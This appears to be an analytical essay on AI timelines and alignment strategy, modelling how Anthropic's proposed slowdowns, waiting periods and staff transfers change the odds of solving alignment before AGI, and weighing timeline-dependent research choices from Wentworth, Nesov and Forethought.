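In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment. It proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

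At today's pace, two extra years would raise the base case from 19% to 24%, which is hard to call a great reduction in risk. If capabilities were halted and alignment research went ten times faster, two years would raise it to 50%. So Amodei's claim holds only if research becomes much faster or the problem is easier than its age suggests.

He gives a reason to expect faster research. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. Someone who takes this literally might count alignment's age from 2023. If the problem is three years old and AGI is one year away, two extra years would double the chance of solving alignment first, from 25% to 50%. But the time-invariant rule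 gives its most optimistic estimates for problems this young, so this calculation overstates the case for the proposal.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four things Amodei would use the time for: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Better monitoring and tests could prevent a disaster even if alignment remained unsolved, but the probability that alignment is solved before AGI would not include that benefit.

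The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic will start with 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A waiting period helps alignment more in the race against AGI than a general slowdown would. It withholds AI help from capabilities research but lets alignment researchers use the new model, so alignment research speeds up relative to capabilities research. The size of the effect depends on how long the wait delays AGI. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60–90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and covers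 every improvement would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The table converts his median delays into gains in the base case.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Gain at today's pace of alignment research | Gain if alignment research is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.7–1.0 points | 7–9 points |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 4 weeks | 0.2 points | 2 points |
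| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |

Lifland says uncertainty around these medians is large and the model probably understates the effect of the pretraining delay slightly. His delay estimates also come from a model with earlier AGI dates than the base case, so the conversion is approximate. A six-week delay postpones AGI by only days because research continues in the meantime.

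Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens of technical staff from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The earlier estimate of about 10,000 person-years in total, growing by 20% a year, implies that the whole field now does around 1,700 person-years a year. A hundred more people would increase that by 6%. If the increase lasted six years and progress were proportional to effort, it would add 0.9 points, more than the 14-day wait adds at today's pace. This is an upper estimate because many of these people will work on security and monitoring, but the transfer also takes labour away from capabilities research.

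Critics think this is far too little. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

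The time-invariant rule implies delays on the same scale as Lifland's. At today's pace, an even chance of solving alignment first requires AGI to be 26 years away, which means delaying it by 20 years. A 90% chance requires a delay of 228 years. If alignment research runs ten times faster during a halt to capabilities research, the delays fall to 2 and 23 years. Halting capabilities research until alignment is solved guarantees that alignment comes first, but under the rule nobody can say in advance how long the halt would last.

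### What delay costs, and who else has to join

Delaying AGI postpones whatever good it would do. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

We can roughly compare the lives saved and lost through delay by counting only people alive today. We assume an 8% chance of extinction without further progress on alignment, which is Dalrymple's upper figure, and that a solution removes the whole risk. A one-year delay at today's pace adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability that alignment is solved first, which lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 points. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves about 16 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, the delay would lead to 30 million deaths that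 AGI would have prevented, nearly twice the number of lives it would save.

Other inputs reverse the result. The February survey implied a 31% risk when AGI arrives first, though this includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. At that risk, the same delay saves about 60 million lives. With an 8% risk and a tenfold halt, it saves about 124 million. Cures would also take years to reach everyone, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept much longer delays. The argument from medical benefits is therefore strongest against delays in which alignment research continues at its ordinary speed.

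A leading company that stops alone delays AGI only until the next developer catches up. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the leading American companies a few months apart, and Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. If every American company stopped for six to twelve months and no Chinese company did, the chance of solving alignment before AGI would rise by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points at today's pace of alignment research, or by 11 to 19 points at ten times that pace. A single company that used a three-month lead to stop could raise it by 0.6 points at today's pace, or 6 at ten times that pace. These estimates assume that whoever builds AGI has the alignment method and uses it.

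This is why Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft. Holding back rivals lengthens the front-runners' lead, so they can delay for longer without being overtaken.

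Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks it is too short to provide the many years needed, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would help separate his worry about rivals from his other reasons for going ahead.

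The politics of delay are not promising. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Months earlier, Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did endorse Amodei's essay in September, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But endorsing an essay is much easier than stopping a training run, so Giansiracusa may still be right.

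Researchers might also run out of useful work during a long halt. If alignment research depends on new models to study, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, they will gradually learn all they can from the present ones. Suppose alignment research is ten times faster than today when the halt starts, and its pace halves with each further year without new models. The first year produces 7.2 years of progress at today's pace and raises the base-case chance to 34%. A second year raises it to 39%. A permanent halt would produce only 14.4 years of progress and raise the chance to 44%.

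On these assumptions, half of the progress comes in the first year, so several short halts, one after each new generation of models, would be better than a single long one. Amodei's preference for checkpoints fits this reasoning. NDTV Profit describes a system in which a model that reaches a set capability level must show specific safety properties before its developer can go further. Researchers who work mainly on theory and don't need new models have less reason to expect the slowdown and more reason to want a long halt.

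### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

Some people argue that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should act as if AGI is close, even if they think it probably isn't, because that is where their work would matter most. The race formula gives some support to this. The value of a little extra alignment progress, per year of progress, is

gain in solved-first probability = 26 / (26 + t)²

By this measure, a year of the whole field's work is worth 3.3 points if AGI is 2 years away, 2.5 if it is 6 and 1.0 if it is 24, so it is worth more than three times as much at 2 years as at 24.

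Doubling the field from now until AGI adds 6 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment in time if AGI is 2 years away, 13 points if it is 6 years away and 17 points if it is 24 years away. The 24-year effort adds the most in total, but it takes twelve times as long as the 2-year effort. One person's share of the work also shrinks as the field grows. If the field grew 20% a year, it would be about 80 times larger after 24 years, and one person's share of a year's work would be about one eightieth of what it is now.

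Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers how good the future would be without an AI takeover, which the race leaves out. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens, because averting a takeover matters less if the future would go badly anyway. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, separately estimated that value.

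| Automation by end of | Mia's value of the future | Will's value of the future | Gain per extra year of alignment progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 | 3.6 points |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 | 2.1 points |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 1.3 points |

The last column applies the formula above with AGI 1, 9 and 19 years away. The two researchers disagree widely about how good the future will be, but both rate AGI arriving in 2035 highest. A fast transition makes it easier for a small group to seize control, and a late one gives China more influence, which they expect to lead to concentrated power more often.

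To be as valuable as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by 29% more on Mia's numbers and 54% more on Will's. The formula gives the 2027 work a 68% advantage, so it is still more valuable, by 30% on Mia's figures and 9% on Will's. Both margins are too small to rely on. Forethought calls its numbers rough and says that estimates made on a different day could have favored short timelines.

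The result also depends on the falling hazard rate. On Apart's bell curve for the alignment date, which is centred on 2037, an extra year of progress adds 3.1 percentage points if automation comes at the end of 2027 and 4.7 if it comes at the end of 2035. The extra year then adds more in the medium case, even before considering the value of the future. Something similar should hold if alignment is a sequence of steps and success is likely only once most of them are done.

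Timelines also affect money and labour differently. On a 2027 timeline, Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars, because new projects and new researchers take too long to get going. It therefore advises experienced people who can start at once to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. The race implies the same. If money takes two years to turn into research, it buys no research when AGI is one year away and seven years of research when AGI is nine years away.

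Longer timelines also give resources more time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. This growth raises a funder's share of the field only if it exceeds the field's own growth, which has been about 20% a year. A better reason to save may be that once AI can do a research job reliably, a funder can hire any number of copies without training them. Chen and colleagues' agents already cost far less per hour than people. Saving for this makes sense if a funder expects a long period of controllable, human-level AI, but not if they expect AI to pass through that stage in months.

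None of this accounts for how likely each date is. Someone who gives 2027 a 10% chance and 2035 a 30% chance would need three times as much leverage in the 2027 case to prefer it, and both the formula and Forethought's estimates give less than that.

### Which research to choose

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks AGI timelines mostly don't matter for people deciding what to study. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), he reasons that it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at the time. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they expect it in 10 years or 100. For recruitment, the threshold is about five years, because a brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study.

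We can check this with the race formula. Suppose the best current idea has a 5% chance of working and takes 18 months to put into use. A team can implement it or search for a better one, but not both. The search has to succeed 18 months before AGI arrives, so its chance is

(t − 1.5) / (24.5 + t)

If AGI is 2 years away, a search for a new idea has a 1.9% chance of succeeding in time, and the team should implement the idea it has. If AGI is 6 years away, the chance is 15%, and the team should search. The two options are equally likely to succeed when AGI is about 2.9 years away. This switch point is 1.8 years if the current idea has a 1% chance of working, and 4.4 years if it has a 10% chance. For every date beyond the switch point, the team should search, as Wentworth says.

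But his argument also implies that timelines matter a great deal once AGI may be two or three years away. In 2022 he could say that most people who made estimates were confident it was further off than that. In late 2026 the Metaculus median for weak AGI is less than a year away, and Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Anyone who takes those forecasts seriously should want some teams to prepare the best current methods for use, even if other teams keep searching for better ones.

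*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply, accepts both of Wentworth's thresholds but disputes the probabilities. It estimated that AGI was roughly ten years away, with about a 5% chance that an AI would begin to improve itself explosively within five. Since there might be as little as five years, it concludes that mentorship and research that needs many years of consecutive thought are worth less. In the base case, a recruit who studies for four years has two years left to contribute, while an experienced researcher has six, so the recruit must become three times as productive to contribute as much. With AGI 24 years away, being 20% more productive is enough.

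The reply also warns that the first dangerous system may not resemble current models. Wentworth agrees that the type of system matters, but thinks researchers should directly study what type it will be instead of inferring it from a date. For instance, interpretability methods built for today's networks could fail on a different design no matter when it arrives.

#### Leaving the work to AI researchers

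Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research people would need decades to finish is still worth starting when timelines are short, because AI researchers could take it over. With a partly developed research agenda, people can tell a capable AI what to pursue and rely less on its own judgement about what is worth doing. Nesov thinks this applies especially to decision theory and to agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, since interpretability and control research may pay off soon anyway.

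Suppose a line of research needs 12 years of work at today's pace, AGI is six years away, and AI makes research ten times faster in the final year before AGI. If the research started only in that final year, AI would do ten years' worth and fall short. If people had worked on it for the first five years, AI would need only about eight months to finish.

In this example, early work decides the outcome only for projects that need between 10 and 15 years. AI would finish shorter projects without it, and longer ones would remain unfinished even with it. Nesov's case therefore rests mostly on the value of good directions, which the arithmetic leaves out. That case also suggests postponing work that AI will soon do easily. In the comments on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic likewise recommends delaying projects that consist mainly of engineering.

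Jurkovic adds that someone has to decide to give the work to AI. If the leaders of AI companies do not respect an agenda, their AI researchers probably won't pursue it, so he advises people with unusual ideas to work on their credibility. Wentworth replies that no company has a lasting advantage and that outsiders can use nearly the best models to pursue their own agendas. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objects that companies might stop offering their best models to the public, and that a 90-day gap could become very large if progress accelerated. Events in 2026 support Ruthenis, since The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

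Charbel-Raphaël disagrees most sharply. He thinks short timelines cut the value of long-horizon research by about a factor of ten. Distant theory takes time away from work on current systems and policy, and a mistaken agenda could misdirect future AI researchers. He also suspects that researchers who already do long-horizon work find the argument for it convenient.

Since then, evidence on how well AI agents do research has made Nesov's position harder to defend for the theoretical work he most wants to protect. Chen and colleagues' agents did well on problems with a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled open-ended questions badly. Agent foundations has no score, and people find it hard to tell good work in the field from bad. So AI is least ready to take over the agendas that most need it to finish them. These agendas could still be good bets for people who expect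 AI to learn research judgement before AGI arrives, or who expect a long halt.
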